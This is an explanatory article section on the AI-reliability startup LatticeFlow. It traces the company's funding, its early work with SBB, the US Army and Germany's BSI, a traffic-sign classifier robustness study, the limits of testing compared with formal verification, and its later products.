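The company raised $2.8 million in a seed round led by btov, a Swiss venture capital firm, and Global Founders Capital. Startupticker.ch mistakenly called this a Series B, which is normally a start-up's third round, after a seed round and a Series A. Vechev told Ilieva that the seed money would let the company work on its product and "solve the core problems" for several years, and that a larger Series A would then pay for selling the product worldwide.

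The Series A came 21 months later, in October 2022, and raised $12 million. LatticeFlow put its total funding at $14.8 million, the sum of the two rounds, so that total includes no earlier round.

### The first users

In January 2021 the company named three users: Swiss Federal Railways (SBB), the US Army and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). ETH Zurich wrote that they were "already working with" the company, the press release said they were "already using the system", and Switzerland Global Enterprise called them "large clients". Startupticker's *Company profile* later listed SBB, the BSI and the US Department of Defense among organisations that had adopted the platform. "Working with" is probably the most accurate description for January 2021, because the product was still in development.

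SBB joined a project with LatticeFlow, ETH Zurich and Siemens. The railway wanted to replace some manual track inspections, which put workers in danger, with a train that photographs the rails and an AI system that looks for defects in the pictures. As LatticeFlow described the project, the partners would assess SBB's models on the company's platform and improve them if necessary. The system had to detect defects despite scratches on the lens, raindrops and snow. The partners would also study how existing safety standards apply to AI on the railways. Around 2022, swiss.tech's *Quality control for AI* still listed SBB among customers that were "trialling" the platform. Neither account reports how the models performed or whether SBB bought anything after the trial.

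The US Army's part is less clear. In August 2023, LatticeFlow (2023) described a three-year engagement with the Army, which would have begun at about the time the company was founded. The best-documented result is a research paper, *Toward Mission-Critical AI* (Linkov, Stoddard and colleagues, 2023), whose nine authors include Bielik and Tsankov. Igor Linkov, of the US Army Corps of Engineers, presented the approach at a conference hosted by NATO's cyber defence centre. In one example from the company, the performance of a model for detecting aircraft dropped to 75 per cent when the aircraft were above cities. The company also reported that a system made of several models could perform 150 times worse even when each model seemed to lose little performance, but it didn't explain what it had measured to get that figure.

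The Army also awarded the company a prize, but only after the funding announcement, so the announcement can't have referred to it. The US armed forces opened the xTechGlobal AI competition in April 2021 to small companies and other newcomers to defence work from Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Sarantinos (2021) reported in *Joint services announce winners of global AI competition* that they received 26 proposals and chose ten finalists. LatticeFlow came second and received $50,000, while MarshallAI came first and received $70,000. LatticeFlow (2021) announced that it had won the challenge, which overstates second place, though the Army did call the top three "the winning companies". The judges were interested in working further with the finalists, but neither that interest nor the prize was a purchase.

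INSAIT called the US Army a customer in 2022. LatticeFlow's release on its funding that year also named Siemens Mobility, Intenseye, Voxel AI and Carscan as customers. These four are the most likely early buyers, although the release gives no contract details. Siemens had also been a partner in the SBB project, so that research may have led to a sale.

### The German traffic sign study

The BSI's research project with the founders is the best documented of the three. All four founders wrote a technical report on the reliability of traffic sign classifiers, which the BSI published in 2020. The BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area* presents the work as the office's own case study, its first on how far such systems can be tested under different conditions. In August 2021, *Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) summarised the results. Tsankov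 was also an author, alongside three members of the BSI's staff.

The researchers trained two networks on a public collection of nearly 52,000 photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. One network, which had already been trained on a large general collection of pictures, reached an accuracy of 99.0 per cent, and the other, trained from scratch, reached 97.4 per cent. The researchers then altered the test pictures in many ways and calculated a robustness score for each kind of change. The score is the share of pictures for which the network gives the right answer under every version of the change. If the score for rotations up to 15 degrees is 86.5 per cent, then for 13.5 per cent of the pictures the researchers found a rotation that made the network give a wrong answer.

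Both networks scored at least 93.9 per cent for rotation, for changes in brightness and hue, and for one common kind of image noise. They did much worse when every pixel could change slightly and independently, the kind of change that DeepPoly and most other verifiers deal with. The network trained from scratch stayed correct on about half the pictures, and the other network, though more accurate, on almost none.

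The networks also performed poorly in conditions closer to those on a real road. They became much more fragile when some parts of a picture grew brighter and others darker, as happens when a surface reflects light unevenly, and their robustness to a single sticker on the sign was very low. Combining changes usually made the networks less robust. The score was 94.7 per cent for shifting the picture and 93.0 per cent for rescaling it, but 85.5 per cent for both together. The separate tests found failures on at most 12.3 per cent of the pictures and the combined test on 14.5 per cent, so at least 2.2 per cent of the pictures passed each test alone but failed the combination.

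The researchers examined the failures and found that the network trained from scratch was weak in certain conditions, including direct sunlight and very low brightness. They suggested adding suitable images to the training data. The study thus followed most of the plan that the company announced in January 2021. Berghoff and colleagues cautioned that they had trained their networks with very limited resources, and they expected car makers' models to be more robust on average.

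### Testing compared with proof

A test that finds no failure is weaker evidence than one that finds a failure, which proves the network is not robust because anyone can run the network on that picture and see the wrong answer. For example, the small network used earlier to explain DeepPoly picks class A when x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.25, but it picks class B whenever x2 is below zero. If ε is 0.26, x2 can fall as low as −0.01, so the failures fill a strip 0.01 wide in a range 0.52 wide, or about 1.9 per cent of the allowed inputs. If an engineer tries 100 of those inputs at random, there is a 14 per cent chance that all of them miss the strip. A sound verifier would never certify the network as robust at this ε, however narrow the strip.

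More tests reduce the uncertainty but don't remove it. If a model passes on 3,000 pictures drawn at random, an engineer can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 pictures of that sort. If the 3,000 pictures contain no snow, this assurance doesn't extend to pictures with snow. The calculation is also little help in judging the risk from an attacker, who looks for the rare failures on purpose.

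A proof leaves no such gaps within the set of pictures it covers, but it guarantees nothing outside that set. Berghoff and colleagues wrote that verification methods did not yet scale to the large networks used in practice, and that most covered only small changes to pixels. They cited AI2 and DeepPoly among these methods. They also warned that a proof about a few kinds of change could create a false sense of security about the others.

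The assessment is striking because Tsankov had co-written the AI2 paper and signed this one seven months after Vechev spoke of mathematical assurance. The founders had not necessarily given up on proof, since the same paper called for intense research into guarantees, with practical use as a medium-term goal. But a company that had to sell something in 2021 or 2022 could offer to look for the conditions in which SBB's models failed, not to prove that they would work in rain and snow.

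### The platform of October 2022

The product LatticeFlow was selling by its Series A fits this reasoning. According to AIwire's *LatticeFlow Secures $12M to Eliminate AI Data and Model Blind Spots* (2022), the company called itself the only platform that could automatically find and fix errors in AI data and models. Atlantic Bridge and OpenOcean led the round, and both earlier investors invested again.

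According to the company's release, the platform did two things. It searched collections of up to millions of pictures for wrong labels, poor-quality pictures and biases. It also looked for a model's blind spots, the kinds of picture the model handles badly, and repaired them with what the company called targeted data augmentation. Augmentation means making additional training pictures by altering existing ones.

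The release illustrates this with a model that inspects photographs of cars for damage. People who photograph a scratch often point at it, so many pictures of damage also contain a finger. A model trained on these pictures can learn that a finger means damage and may then report damage wherever someone points at a car. To correct this, LatticeFlow removed the fingers from all the pictures, so the model had to learn from the scratches.

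A robustness proof would probably have missed this fault, because removing a finger from a picture changes the picture far more than any useful ε allows. Searching the data works better for this kind of error. It is harder to judge how well the platform did this, because the company gave no figures for the model before and after the repair.

The company also claimed that 90 per cent of models never reach production, and INSAIT's account of the same funding round gave 87 per cent, but neither cited a source.

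Talking to customers may have influenced the product as much as the limits of verification did. According to swiss.tech, the founders decided to scale up and automate the platform after discussing reliability with more than 100 companies. Tsankov said that AI teams often still looked for systematic errors by hand, which was almost impossible with very large datasets.

### What passed from ETH Zurich to the company

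Krause, then head of the ETH AI Center, said in 2021 that the founders wanted the company to "help transfer the technology developed at ETH to industry". How much of that technology reached the first product is unclear. The releases on the two funding rounds do not state that the platform contained ERAN or any other ETH software, and the 2022 release doesn't mention ERAN. There is also no public evidence of a licence from the university. LatticeFlow could still have used ERAN, since it is open source.

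The strongest statement of a link comes from swiss.tech, which traces LatticeFlow's concept and first tools to the SRI Lab in 2017. It doesn't name the tools or say whether any of their code survived in the platform. Startupticker's *Swiss AI Award 2022 goes to LatticeFlow* credits the company itself with building the world's first systems for reasoning about deep learning models. These were probably the lab's verifiers, which predate the company.

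Silverman, in *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI*, states that the platform built by Safe Intelligence, a spin-out from Imperial College London, uses verification techniques from the university's computing department. LatticeFlow's funding releases contain no similar statement about ETH Zurich, but the founders certainly brought expertise from there. They had spent years studying how neural networks fail, and the traffic sign study applied that knowledge to rotations, pixel changes and other alterations that the SRI Lab had worked on.

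### Later products

LatticeFlow kept its mission but applied it to new kinds of models and new customers. Its *About us* page still describes the aim as helping teams build AI systems "that companies and users can trust". In 2023 it began selling assessments of data quality and model robustness based on ISO standards. In 2024, with ETH Zurich and INSAIT, it launched COMPL-AI, a framework that turns the requirements of the EU AI Act into technical tests for large language models. That year it also received about $3 million from Innosuisse, the Swiss innovation agency, for a platform connecting such tests with companies' rules for AI. In September 2026 it released a benchmark of political bias in AI models, and LatticeFlow's *Political Bias Grows as the Adoption of Chinese AI Models Accelerates* (2026) reported that this bias had grown.
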